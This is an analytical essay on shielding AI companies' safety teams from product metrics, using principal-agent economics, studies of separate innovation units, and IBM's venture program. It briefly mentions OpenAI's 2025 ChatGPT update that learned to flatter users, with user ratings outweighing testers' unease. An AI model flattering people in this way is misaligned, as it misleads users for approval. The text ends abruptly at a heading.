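# Shielding safety teams in AI companies from product metrics

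## How product metrics press on a safety team

A safety team at an AI company works mainly to find, measure or reduce harm from the company's own models. Some members write tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Others train models to refuse certain requests, or study how people come to harm while using a product. Red teams deliberately attack or misuse a model to find its failures before others do. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both employ such staff and depend commercially on the products those staff examine.

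Product metrics, such as daily users, return visits, thumbs-up ratings, revenue, and launch dates, measure commercial success. They don't inherently conflict with safety, since a model has to be used to be helpful, and a thumbs-down often marks a real fault. But these metrics arrive quickly and look precise, whereas prevented harms can't be counted. A company that wants candid safety staff has a reason to keep the metrics from determining their work. If it moves them too far from the product, though, they may have no say in release decisions.

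### Where safety work meets the metrics

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company was then updating ChatGPT. After a model has learned from a large body of text, engineers give it prompts, score its answers and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, some reflecting whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules for model behavior, and others reflecting whether users like it. Whoever decides how much each signal counts is trading safety against popularity before any tester has seen the finished model.

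A candidate model then goes through a series of checks. Staff run it on test sets for math, coding and conversation, and experienced model designers talk to it to see how it behaves. It then goes through safety evaluations, some of which can block a launch. In spring 2025, OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while its tests for deception and invented facts were used more to track progress. Models that might be frontier models, meaning those near the limit of what AI can do, also went through red teaming and checks for severe risks. The last check was an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with other users'.

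The people who decide whether to launch a model see the testers' findings and the user metrics together. They make this decision at a release gate, a checkpoint that the model must pass before deployment.

### The channels of pressure

Pressure on safety staff seldom looks like open opposition. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), based on 25 interviews with ethics workers at technology companies, found that colleagues mostly welcomed their goals but that the work still met friction from several sides. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compared four AI organizations, all with governance structures and public commitments to responsible AI. None openly dismissed those principles, but competition made deployment more urgent, and that urgency limited escalation (taking a concern to someone with more authority).

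Safety concerns normally go up through the reporting line. A tester's manager decides which concerns to pass on, how strongly to word them, and which tests to drop when time runs short. If the manager is also responsible for a launch date, a serious finding is bad news for them. The manager usually writes the tester's performance review and influences bonuses and promotions as well. Seeing last year's promotions go to people who helped ship can lead a tester to go easy without being told to.

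Product metrics also press on safety teams through the allocation of staff and computing power. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of "responsible AI" work, which covers fairness, transparency and privacy as well as safety. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies often gave this work a lower priority than the rest of AI development. Staff described severely understaffed teams and insecure jobs. Companies assigned engineers to the core models first, and some practitioners said that colleagues had avoided the field for work with better resources. A red team that wants to run thousands of attacks on a model also has to compete for chips with the engineers training the next model and with paying customers.

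In several studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues, practitioners had to fit their evaluations into timelines and budgets set by model developers or product teams, and some could check for bias only superficially. Leaders often pushed back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural conflict of interest at the leading AI developers, including internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their tests or sign off early.

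This evidence has limits. Brundage and colleagues are arguing for outside audits, and most of the studies in the review rest on interviews with no more than a few dozen people, who were often describing their own lack of resources. Much of that work also concerned fairness, explainability and documentation rather than tests of the most capable models. The studies show that these channels exist at many employers, but they are a poor guide to how strong the pressure is at OpenAI or Anthropic.

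Company shares are a different channel of pressure because safety staff hold them themselves. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reported that employees' options and other share awards were worth nearly $250 billion at the offer price, in a company with about 5,300 staff. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*, put the average above $40 million. Early hires pull that average up. Cameron cited an estimate that up to 2,800 employees, roughly half the workforce, hold more than $10 million each. For someone with $10 million in shares, a 10 percent fall in the price costs $1 million.

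OpenAI's staff also have money at stake. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out US$14 billion in shares by June 2026. That month Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, noted that within a fortnight both companies had called for a global slowdown in frontier AI, released flagship models and filed to go public. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, a news report from before the listing, describes how caution could hurt the share price. If OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot first, analysts may decide that Anthropic is slow and too safe, even if Anthropic believes it made the right call. Changing a safety team's reporting line does not remove its members' financial stake, because employees keep their shares whichever unit they join.

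### The multitask model

Economists worked out the logic of this problem long before AI companies existed. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay fixed wages when bonuses should make people work harder. They studied jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

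In the model the employer pays a wage

w = αx + β

where x is measured performance, β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus rate. The worker divides effort among the tasks, and the personal cost depends only on the total, so that an hour of one task is exactly as tiring as an hour of another. The worker will therefore move hours to whichever task pays more for the next hour. An hour on a task that the employer cannot measure pays nothing extra. Any bonus at all on the measured task is then enough to draw every hour there.

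Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will willingly do some work without a bonus. Now suppose the whole job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task. If α is above zero, the worker drops that task and the employer gets no value. If α is below zero, the worker drops the measured task and does less work overall. If α is zero, the worker does not mind how the hours are divided between the tasks and will follow instructions, so the employer can ask for the best mix. A flat wage is therefore best, even if the worker has no dislike of uncertain pay, which was how earlier theory usually explained weak bonuses.

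Suppose a tester has 40 hours a week to divide between launch work (a) and risk finding (b), and likes the two equally. The value to the company is √(a × b), which is highest with an even split, at √(20 × 20) = 20. The company then adds a bonus of one dollar for each hour of launch work. An even split now earns the tester $20, while 40 hours of launch work earn $40. The tester therefore spends all 40 hours on launch work, as they would for a bonus of even one cent an hour, and the value falls to √(40 × 0) = 0.

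Few real testers are that indifferent, and many took the job because they care about the risks. Their hours would drift rather than jump. The early drift is cheap, which makes it easy to miss: 30 hours of launch work and 10 of risk finding still yield 17.3, so half the risk finding has gone for a loss of 13 percent. At 36 and 4 the value is 12, and at 39 and 1 it is 6.2. For gradual cases like this, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a rule. A bonus on the measured task is worth paying only if

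B₁ − d × B₂ > 0

where B₁ is the value of one more hour of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more hour of unmeasured work, and d is the number of unmeasured hours that the extra measured hour displaces. How easily the company can measure launch work does not settle the matter. It also has to ask what that work crowds out.

One remedy is to weaken the incentives by taking launch work out of the tester's bonus and review, and asking for the even split. Counting the vulnerabilities a tester finds would be a flawed alternative, since the tester could raise the count with many trivial ones. Companies have tried something similar with documentation. Deng and colleagues found studies in which good documentation of model evaluations had become part of some employees' performance indicators, which kept people at a laborious task. Other studies in the review recorded a worry that documentation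 was turning into a compliance exercise. This is a smaller version of the multitask problem, because a document is much easier to check than the thought behind it.

Shares make flat pay harder to achieve, because someone on a fixed salary who also owns $10 million of the company is not neutral about a launch. Shares can also encourage caution, because people who own an asset in the 1991 model have a reason to protect its future value, and a safety disaster would hurt shareholders badly. But a share price reflects only the harm that investors foresee and expect the company to pay for, so shares give a tester much less reason to worry about other harm to outsiders.

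The other remedy is to separate the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, under their assumptions, each task should have a single owner, and the tasks hardest to measure should all go to one person, with weaker bonuses than the colleague who does the measurable work. In the example, two testers with 40 hours each produce a value of √(40 × 40) = 40 whether they both split their time evenly or one does launch work and the other looks for risks. If they specialize, though, the company can pay the launch tester a strong bonus without reducing the hours spent on finding risks.

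Holmstrom and Milgrom warned that their model exaggerates how freely employers can split tasks between jobs, since producing output and maintaining quality cannot always be separated. An AI company can easily give a red team its own staff and budget. The reward signals in training are much harder to separate, because safety and user approval feed into a single score.

The formula counts an hour of risk finding as valuable in itself, but finding a flaw is worth nothing if nobody fixes it. Even when the jobs are separate, someone must weigh the finding against the metric, and if that person's own bonus depends on the launch, they face the same pressure that separating the jobs was meant to remove. The evidence may also look very unequal, as it did when OpenAI released a ChatGPT update in April 2025, with figures from thousands of users on one side and a few testers' unease on the other. Complete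 isolation wouldn't help either, because the formula is symmetrical and also gives 0 for 40 hours of risk finding with no launch work.

### Terms and questions for comparing cases

Management researchers have studied similar choices for decades, mostly in connection with innovation. The organization theorist James March distinguished exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the improvement and use of what already works. Exploitation tends to produce results sooner and more visibly, which is one reason a company may want to avoid judging exploration by the measures it uses for its main business. Safety work resembles exploration in that its benefits are late and uncertain, but success in safety work may mean stopping a product rather than adding one.

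Structural separation places an activity in a unit with its own staff, goals, measures and reporting line. Embedding puts specialists inside the teams whose work they should influence. A company that separates a unit usually needs an integration mechanism to reconnect it, such as a shared senior team, a joint committee or staff rotation. In absorption, the company merges the unit back into the core business, and the unit then takes on the core's goals and measures.

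These labels can hide a good deal. A separate team may depend on a product chief for its budget, and an embedded specialist may have the right to stop a launch. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) used more concrete questions in interviews about company AI ethics teams, asking where the team sat, what goals its leaders had set, whether product teams had to involve it, and at what stage. Five questions along those lines fit a spacecraft program or a bank as well as an AI company:

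1. To whom does the unit report? The answer matters most when that person also answers for a launch date or a revenue target.
2. What is it judged by? This includes formal reviews and bonuses, the unwritten grounds for promotion, and any shares that its members hold.
3. Who controls its people and resources? A unit can keep its name and its mandate while someone else reassigns its engineers or its computing power.
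4. What can it do at release: advise, delay or block? Advice leaves the decision with others, a delay buys time for more tests, and a block holds until the unit lifts it or someone with higher authority overrules it.
5. What information does it see? A unit that receives only a finished model, a few days before launch, cannot examine the choices made in training, and one that never sees usage data may miss how people come to harm.

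## What research on separate innovation units found

### From March's model to the ambidextrous organization

James March illustrated the conflict between exploration and exploitation in 1991 with a computer model of a learning organization, which Fang, Lee and Schilling describe in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks* (2006). Employees start with different beliefs, some right and some wrong, and the organization has an official set of beliefs, which March called its code. In each round, the code moves toward the beliefs of the employees who know more, and all employees move toward the code. Knowledge improves, but employees also become more alike, and learning stops once everyone agrees, even if they agree on something false. When employees adopt the code quickly, the organization improves fast but stops learning early. It ends up knowing more when they adopt the code slowly,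 because some keep unpopular but correct beliefs long enough for the code to include them.

Tushman and O'Reilly, two business-school professors, turned this into a question of organizational design in 1996. They argued that companies go through long periods of small improvements, broken by sudden changes that can make an established product obsolete. A company that adapts its culture and strategy too closely to present conditions will struggle when those conditions change. They called a company "ambidextrous" if it could pursue small improvements and radical innovation at the same time. In the design they came to recommend, the new venture is a separate unit with its own staff and working habits, but its head belongs to the same senior team as the heads of the established business. The separation keeps the established business's habits out of the new unit, and the senior team makes sure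 the unit still gets money, staff and customers from that business.

The worry about safety teams is similar. Testers who work closely with product staff may come to share their colleagues' view of what is safe to launch, and would then no longer raise the objections the company hired them to raise.

### The study of 35 breakthrough projects

The best-known evidence for the ambidextrous design comes from O'Reilly and Tushman's *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004). With three colleagues, they followed 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries and sorted them by how the company had organized each one.

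| Design | Place in the company | Attempts | Reported success | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambidextrous | Separate unit, joined to the existing senior management | 15 | Over 90% | 68–99.8% |
| Functional | Inside the regular departments and reporting lines | 7 | 25% | 4–71% |
| Cross-functional team | Inside the company, outside its management hierarchy | 9 | None | 0–34% |
| Unsupported team | Independent unit outside both the company's organization and its hierarchy | 4 | None | 0–60% |

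The last column shows how uncertain the success rates are with such small groups. The ranges assume that "over 90%" means 14 of 15, and that a quarter of the seven projects with functional designs means two successes, or 29 percent, because a quarter of seven is not a whole number. With only four unsupported teams, a design that works half the time would still fail all four times in one case out of 16.

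Chance is still unlikely to explain the overall gap. If design made no difference and the projects were independent of each other, 14 or more of the 16 successes would fall in the ambidextrous group less than once in a million tries. The study's weaknesses are in how the researchers chose and judged the projects.

O'Reilly and Tushman looked for companies trying to make small improvements and breakthroughs at once, so the sample leaves out any that had given up on either. Nobody assigned the designs at random. A chief executive who gives a project its own unit and brings its head into senior management probably believes in it already, and may also give it more money and a better leader. The definition of success was generous, since a project could qualify through sales or by applying what it had learned about a market or technology. Someone who already favors a design could easily find useful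 learning in a project that sold little.

Projects that changed design provide a better comparison, because the company stays the same. Eight switched to the ambidextrous design, and seven of them improved substantially. Three switched away from it, and two of them got substantially worse. But companies often reorganize when a project is going badly, and some of those projects would have recovered anyway. Companies also tend to change several things at once, as *USA Today* did.

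In 1995 USA Today's publisher, Tom Curley, asked Lorraine Cichowski to start an online edition. She hired outsiders, put them on a different floor from the newspaper and gave them their own incentives. By the end of the decade the site was making a small profit but growing slowly. Cichowski sat on Curley's executive team, but its other members saw her unit as a competitor and did little to help. The newspaper took most of the available capital, and talented people left the site. In 2000 Curley replaced her with an executive who supported his plan to share news between the paper, the site and the television stations of the parent company, Gannett. The heads of the units began meeting daily to review stories, though their staff still worked in separate places. Curley dismissed 40 percent of his executive team and tied the remaining members' bonuses to growth across all three media.

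Any of these changes could have helped. The site was a separate unit both before and after 2000, and its first head was already on the senior leadership team. Her colleagues had no reason to help her until Curley replaced many of them and changed their bonuses.

O'Reilly and Tushman also found an exception to their main result, as functional designs did as well as ambidextrous ones when an innovation was meant to replace an existing product directly. *Organizational designs and innovation streams* (Tushman, Smith and colleagues, 2010), by the same research team, covered 13 business units and 22 innovations. It again found that moves to the ambidextrous design went with better innovation results and moves away from it with worse ones. Its overall conclusion, that ambidextrous designs were "relatively more effective" than the others, is more cautious and a safer guide than the figure of 90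 percent.

### Two simulations of partial separation

Unlike case studies, a simulation can show what the same company would have done under another design, although its results depend on the rules the researchers wrote into it. In *Temporarily Divide to Conquer*, Siggelkow and Levinthal (2003) simulated companies that had to find a new set of activities after their market changed. The activities affected one another, so a choice that worked well with one set could work badly with another. One kind of company made every decision at the top, another left decisions to two independent divisions, and a third began with independent divisions and later reunited them.

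A small invented example shows why the order matters. Divisions A and B can each keep their present method or change it.

| Choice | A earns | B earns | Company earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither changes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Only A changes | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Only B changes | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Both change | 7 | 7 | 14 |

Central managers who try one change at a time will keep the company at 10, because either change alone makes it worse off. Rivkin and Siggelkow (2006) describe a general danger that a search will get stuck before managers have looked widely enough. Independent divisions avoid this without planning to. Division A changes because it earns 6 instead of 5, and it ignores the effect on B. That leaves B with 3, so B changes too, and the company reaches 14.

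Suppose A can then share some of its engineers with B, which would lower A's result by 1 and raise B's by 3. If A is independent, it refuses. If the company reunites the divisions, its managers accept because they look at the total, which rises to 16. The company would have reached only 10 if the divisions had always stayed together, and 14 if they had stayed apart. Siggelkow and Levinthal found the same ranking when activities interacted widely across the divisions, with temporary separation giving the best long-run results. If A's choices had no effect on B, the company would lose nothing by leaving the divisions apart.

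The result depends on several assumptions. Managers search close to what the company already does, and they can tell whether a change has raised the earnings they are responsible for. The market doesn't change while they search. Reuniting the divisions is easy because employees don't resent it or leave, and central managers take account of everything either division has gained.

Fang and colleagues asked instead how much contact separate groups should have. They built on March's model but removed the official code, so that employees learned directly from each other. Reality in their simulation is a list of 100 facts, each with the value 1 or −1. Every employee starts with a random belief of 1, −1 or 0 about each fact. The facts come in bundles of five, and an employee earns five points for getting a whole bundle right and nothing otherwise, so a perfect score is 100.

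Employees belong to groups of seven and begin with links only to people nearby. In each round, they look for contacts who score higher than they do and have a 30 percent chance of adopting the majority view among those contacts on each fact. The simulation ends when nobody's views change any more. The researchers ran it many times, each time replacing a different share of the links inside groups with random links to people in other groups.

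The final scores were highest when about a tenth of the links crossed between groups. With more links, employees learned faster but settled sooner on the same beliefs and ended with a lower score. When everyone was linked to everyone else, the average score was only about 37. When groups were completely isolated, it was close to zero, because their members had almost nothing worth copying. A random set of beliefs has a 1 in 243 chance of getting a given bundle right, so there is only about a 3 percent chance that anyone in a group of seven starts with that bundle right.

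A fairly broad range of cross-group links did well, so the tenth shouldn't be read as a staffing rule. The published version, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (2010), extended the result to problems of varying difficulty, changing conditions and staff turnover. The model's assumptions about working life are harder to accept. Everyone faces the same reality and earns points in the same way, employees can see who is doing better than they are, nobody gains from another person's ignorance, and no boss can cut a group's budget.

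### Links between separate units

Jansen, Tempelaar and colleagues (2009), in *Structural Differentiation and Ambidexterity*, looked for the effect of such links in companies. They wrote to the executive directors of 4,000 private firms with at least 25 employees, and in 2005 received 452 answers about how far each firm separated its units and how it connected them. A year later, 230 of the same directors answered questions about innovation. The researchers added each firm's scores for exploratory innovation and for improving existing products, and used the sum to measure ambidexterity.

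Firms with more separation scored higher. With size, age, industry and a few other factors held constant, a firm one standard deviation above average on separation was 0.23 standard deviations above average on ambidexterity. The researchers then added four kinds of links to the calculation:

- **Cross-functional interfaces**, such as job rotation, temporary workgroups and teams drawn from several departments, had a positive effect of 0.15.
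- **Social integration of the senior team**, meaning that its members got along and supported each other, also had an effect of 0.15.
- **Connectedness**, or how easily employees talked to people in other departments and at other ranks, had an effect of 0.17. Separated firms did not have significantly more of it, so it was a help in its own right and did not explain why separation worked.
- **Shared rewards for the senior team**, such as bonuses that depended on the whole firm's results, had an effect of 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero.

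When these links were included in the calculation, the effect of separation itself fell from 0.23 to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. Jansen and colleagues concluded that separation works indirectly, through cross-functional interfaces and a socially integrated senior team. Separation raised the use of cross-functional interfaces by 0.32, so its indirect effect through them was about 0.05 (0.32 × 0.15). Its indirect effect through the senior team was 0.03 (0.20 × 0.15). These figures support a slightly weaker claim than the paper's, because nearly half of the original effect remains and a sample of 230 firms is too small to show whether it is real. The researchers also measured separation and links in the same survey, so they could not tell which came first.

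The finding on rewards fits poorly with the 2004 study, because shared bonuses were part of both successes that O'Reilly and Tushman described at length, *USA Today* and the contact-lens maker Ciba Vision. In 1991 Ciba Vision's president, Glenn Bradley, canceled dozens of small research projects on conventional lenses to pay for six ambitious ones. The new units had their own research, finance and marketing staff, and chose their own reward systems. Their leaders sat in on Bradley's executive meetings and all reported to one vice president, who knew the old business well. Bradley pushed out some executives who fought the shift of money. Ten years later annual sales had more than tripled, to over $1 billion. Perhaps the shared bonuses mattered less there than Bradley's willingness to move the research budget.

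Whether separation helps a company explore and exploit at once is a separate question from whether doing both improves its results. The broadest evidence on the first question comes from *Structural and contextual approaches to ambidexterity* (Fourné, Rosenbusch and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 114 studies covering 33,492 organizations. Separation helped firms of all sizes balance the two activities, and helped more in high-technology settings, but service firms did better without it. These findings point in opposite directions for a company that sells access to a chatbot, because it is both a high-technology firm and a service firm.

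The link to company performance is weaker. Junni, Sarala and colleagues (2013), in *Organizational ambidexterity and performance*, combined earlier studies and found a positive relationship that depended heavily on the setting and the measures used. It was stronger outside manufacturing and in studies that measured performance by opinion. The second finding is a reason for caution, since executives who are pleased with their company's innovation are likely to be pleased with its results too. According to *Learning organizational ambidexterity* (2019), the overall correlation in that analysis was only 0.06 after corrections, which would account for less than half a percent of the differences in performance between companies. Marin Idarraga, Hurtado González and colleagues (2025), in *Ambidexterity and innovation*, reviewed 330 studies and questioned whether ambidexterity directly affects performance.

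A firm's age may also matter. *Managing the tensions between exploration and exploitation*, which combined 52 studies, found a stronger effect on performance among older firms. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

### The case for individual judgment

Gibson and Birkinshaw (2002) argued that exploration doesn't need its own unit. In *Contextual Determinants of Organizational Ambidexterity*, a working paper they published as an article in 2004, they proposed that people in a single unit can do both kinds of work if their leaders create four conditions: ambitious goals, discipline in meeting them, support from managers and trust. In their data from 4,234 people in 41 business units, units with more of these conditions were more ambidextrous, and more ambidextrous units performed better. Asking so many employees is an advantage over relying on one director's opinion of the firm,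 as Jansen and colleagues mostly did, but comparisons between units still rest on 41 cases.

In *Building Ambidexterity Into an Organization*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Birkinshaw and Gibson wrote that many separate research groups had failed to get their ideas accepted because they had too few ties to the core business. Putting a small development team inside a business unit brings it closer to that business, but a manager still decides how much time each person spends on new work. Birkinshaw and Gibson wanted employees to decide for themselves. One of their examples is the operations manager of a coffee and tea distributor in France, who ran his plant four days a week and spent the fifth developing a device that reported impending faults inside vending machines. Someone in a distant research unit might never have noticed the problem. The device worked so well that his counterparts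 in several other countries adopted it.

This is a serious argument for embedding safety work in the teams that build models. An engineer who sets the reward signals for a new model can notice early that it is learning to flatter people and adjust them the same day. A separate tester who first sees the finished model has to persuade someone else to reopen the work. Engineers who feel responsible for safety may also ask better questions than colleagues who leave the subject to another department.

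But people using their own judgment can drift toward measured work, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model. Gibson and Birkinshaw argue that units need demanding goals and discipline as well as support and trust. A unit with only support and trust becomes what the *MIT Sloan Management Review* article calls a "country club." For a product engineer at an AI company, the demanding goals are likely to be about the product.

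The consequences of a bad decision are also different. If the manager in France had wasted his Fridays, his employer would have lost a day of his work each week. An engineer who skips a test because the schedule is tight may leave a fault in a model that millions of people use. Oracle, a software company that Birkinshaw and Gibson admired, avoided formal processes so that people could act quickly on their own. A release gate is a formal process that exists partly because individual judgment can fail under pressure.

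Birkinshaw and Gibson saw the two approaches as complementary, and noted that Hewlett-Packard, 3M and Intel used both. It is less certain whether combining them works better than using either alone. *Complements or Substitutes* (2019) points out that researchers know a good deal about the separate effects of the factors that promote ambidexterity, but much less about how those factors work together.

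### What carries over to safety teams

An innovation unit competes with the core business for money, but it may grow into a business of its own. Ciba Vision's new units, for example, could eventually produce sales. A safety team's work often limits the core product, by making the model refuse some requests or by delaying features and launches. At *USA Today*, reporters began to cooperate with the website and the television stations when they realized that more people would see their stories. A product manager gets no comparable benefit from a delayed launch. Some safety work does help sales, since customers will pay for a model that invents fewer facts, but that work needs the least protection from product metrics.

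The success rates don't carry over to safety teams. Jansen and colleagues scored firms on their new products, new markets and improvements to existing products, so a company that held back a dangerous model would have gained nothing on their scale and might have lost points. O'Reilly and Tushman counted commercial results and useful learning. Neither study measured harm that a company had prevented, and a structure that helps a company develop new products may do little to stop a bad launch.

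A larger difficulty is that O'Reilly and Tushman rely on the senior team to protect the new unit from the old business. That is reasonable when both units are meant to make money and the chief executive only has to be patient. At an AI company, the senior team faces the strongest commercial pressure because it answers to investors, sets launch dates and watches competitors. The executives a safety team would ask for protection are the same people who would have to give up a launch to provide it.

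The methods that worked at *USA Today* and Ciba Vision could make this worse. A bonus for growth across the whole company gave newspaper executives a reason to help the website. At an AI company, the same bonus would give every executive, including the head of safety, a reason to launch. Curley and Bradley also removed executives who resisted their plans, and in an AI company that executive may be the one responsible for safety. The social ties that Jansen and colleagues found helpful could help or hurt safety. Their measure included whether senior colleagues were "quick to defend each other from criticism by outsiders." A head of safety with friends on the executive team may get a better hearing, but may also find it harder to tell one of them that a launch should wait.

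Safety teams need a connection to senior executives. All four unsupported teams in the 2004 study failed, and someone has to bring safety findings to the people who decide on a release. But the research gives little reason to expect that this connection would protect the teams. Protection would have to come from something else, such as a right to delay a launch or a reporting line to people who are not responsible for the product.

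Siggelkow and Levinthal's result does not show that an AI company should set up a safety team for a while and then merge it into research. In the two-division example, the reunited company accepted A's loss of 1 because it also counted B's gain of 3. An AI company has no such total for safety. If B is the safety team and its gain is harm that users avoid, none of that gain appears in the accounts, so managers see only the loss and refuse it. The simulated company also needed to search only once, after a single change in its market, whereas AI companies release new models every few months, with new abilities to test, so the reason for keeping a separate team remains.

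The case for limited contact applies better to AI companies. Testers need some distance to keep their own view of a model, but they also need contact to learn how people use it and to get the faults they find fixed. The kind of contact also matters. In Fang and colleagues' simulation, employees copy contacts with higher scores, and scores depend only on being right about the world. At an AI company, the visible scores are usage and revenue. If the product team looks like the better performer, testers who have more contact with it may learn to think like it. Working together on a particular finding carries less of that risk than sharing a dashboard of growth figures, because people have to discuss the fault itself.

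The exception for substitute products suggests that one design may not suit all safety work. O'Reilly and Tushman found that ordinary departments handled replacements for existing products as well as separate units did. A new version of a chatbot is such a replacement, and adjusting the reward signals in training is part of making it, so the people who do that work have good reason to sit with the engineers. A red team looks for faults that those engineers have missed or would prefer not to find, so sharing their goals would do more harm to its work.

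## What happened when IBM and acquiring firms folded separate units back in

*Meeting the Challenge of Corporate Entrepreneurship* (Garvin and Levesque, 2006) cites research that put the average life of American companies' new-venture groups at only four to five years. As relations with the older divisions worsen, companies usually spin off the new businesses or close them. IBM, by contrast, began shielding a set of new businesses from its normal financial targets in 2000 and moved 14 of them into its ordinary business groups in 2003.

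### Why IBM's new businesses ran out of money

In September 1999 IBM's chief executive, Lou Gerstner, learned that division managers had cancelled a promising project in computing for biotechnology. In an angry memo, he asked his senior team why IBM kept missing new industries. The executives formed a task force, which interviewed members of struggling ventures inside IBM, read the research on innovation and compared IBM with Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and several venture capitalists.

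Garvin and Levesque list six causes that the task force found. IBM's management system rewarded execution and short-term results. Its business model stressed steady profits and rising earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares). Managers relied on financial data to understand markets, but there is no such data for a market that barely exists. They were also preoccupied with existing customers and products. IBM had no good process for choosing, funding and closing new businesses, and too few people who knew how to build them.

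Even managers who didn't oppose new ideas could usually earn more by putting an extra dollar into a known market, so every budget round favored the established business, and new ventures were the first to lose funding in a lean year. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts this. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit gains nothing from a business that may not make a profit for five years.

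### Milestones, money and a senior sponsor

In July 2000 Gerstner promoted John Thompson, the head of IBM's software group, to vice chairman and put him in charge of the new Emerging Business Opportunities program. Thompson had worked at IBM for 34 years, and one member of the task force recalled that his appointment gave the program "huge credibility." He took the job on condition that he control some funding for the ventures himself, and IBM set aside $100 million.

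*Why IBM Will Soar While Apple Stumbles* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2016) describes the ventures as separate from IBM's management system and its concern with short-term profit. That description fits how IBM judged the ventures better than it fits their reporting lines. Each venture's leader reported to the head of an ordinary business group, who was also mainly responsible for the leader's performance review. The leader also reported informally to Thompson. A typical venture had four or five staff of its own and borrowed everyone else, sometimes hundreds of people, from other parts of IBM.

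Thompson therefore wanted leaders who knew how to get help inside the company. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2010) presents choosing insiders over "new blood" as one of the program's less intuitive lessons. Many experienced managers saw the job as a demotion, and one compared it to joining a minor-league team. Senior executives had to handpick the first leaders, partly because their divisions didn't want to let them go.

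IBM judged the ventures mainly by milestones, such as the number of customers trying a product, partnerships with software companies, development checkpoints and mentions by technology columnists. Thompson reviewed the results with each leader in monthly meetings that lasted several hours. They looked for weak points in the venture's strategy, whereas IBM's ordinary reviews compared financial results with the plan. Bruce Harreld, who later took over from Thompson, told leaders, "The worse you look, the better this meeting is going to go." He told them to stop pretending that everything was under control.

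The finance staff also watched for divisions that quietly cut a venture's money, reviewing spending and milestones in the same meeting. Spending under budget could be thrift and missed milestones could be poor management, but when a venture showed both, the division had often held back the money, which a finance executive called "a foul." An AI company could make the same comparison for a red team. If the team has used much less computing power than its allotment and hasn't finished its tests, someone may have given its chips to another project.

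By 2006 IBM had started 25 such ventures in five years. Three had failed, and the others ranged from successful businesses to ones still developing. Garvin and Levesque put the additional revenue at more than $6 billion in 2002, more than $10 billion in 2003 and $15 billion in 2004. *Organizational Ambidexterity* (O'Reilly, Harreld and Tushman, 2009), the best-known account of the program, gives a total of $15.2 billion. According to Stanford's summary of the paper, the ventures raised IBM's sales by 19 percent, compared with 9 percent for acquisitions.

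These figures are hard to check. Harreld ran the program he wrote about, and IBM had engaged Tushman and O'Reilly to support it, according to the *Preface and Acknowledgments* of the management book *Corporate Explorer*. Garvin and Levesque give $15 billion as the revenue of a single year, while O'Reilly and Tushman describe a similar sum as all the growth the ventures had contributed by 2006. None of these figures shows how much of the new revenue replaced sales of older IBM products.

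### The transfer of 2003 and the years after it

Thompson retired in September 2002. The program continued because Harreld kept up the monthly meetings and had similar authority. In August 2003 Sam Palmisano, who had succeeded Gerstner as chief executive, suggested to Harreld that "maybe we're hugging the EBOs too closely." In response, Harreld moved 14 ventures out of the program almost overnight. He asked only whether each had clear leadership and a clear strategy, and left operational problems to the business groups.

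The ventures' leaders already reported to the heads of those groups, so the transfer mainly took away their protection. IBM tried to keep some of that protection by tightening the groups' quarterly reviews and sending corporate strategy staff to attend them. Each group had to report on its ventures in a monthly letter to the chairman, and Harreld met every group head twice a year to make sure that IBM's traditional culture wasn't stifling the ventures.

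Revenue rose by up to half in 2004, the first full year after the transfer, so absorption did no immediate damage visible in sales. But Harreld had picked ventures that were ready to leave, and a business with customers and a good plan can grow for some time on earlier work. The figures also can't show whether the groups kept starting new businesses after their monthly meetings with headquarters ended.

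Later, earnings per share became the center of IBM's planning. In May 2007 the company promised investors $11 a share by 2010, about $5 more than it was earning. According to IT Jungle's *IBM Outlines its Long-Term Financial Goals to Wall Street* (2007), IBM expected $1.10 of the increase from share buybacks, $1 from greater efficiency and 75 cents from growth in its existing businesses. IBM announced in its 2010 annual report that it had met the goal. Palmisano called the plan for 2015 "a management model" built around the drivers of earnings per share. Growth was one of those drivers, but the task force had named this emphasis on earnings per share as a reason new businesses starved.

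Kelleher (2014) reported in *Fortune* that by March 2014 IBM's revenue was shrinking and the company was struggling to reach its next target of $20 a share. By June 2016 revenue had fallen for 14 quarters. O'Reilly and Tushman still expected IBM to recover because they thought it had learned from the ventures how to grow through experiments. They quoted a senior executive's estimate that the first ventures now produced 45 percent of IBM's profits.

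The transfer can't fairly be blamed for the decline, since a company of IBM's size can lose revenue for many reasons. But IBM had changed how it judged only the ventures, not the rest of the company. Once the ventures moved into the business groups, they depended on Harreld and his colleagues to keep asking about them.

### How often buyers fold in the firms they acquire

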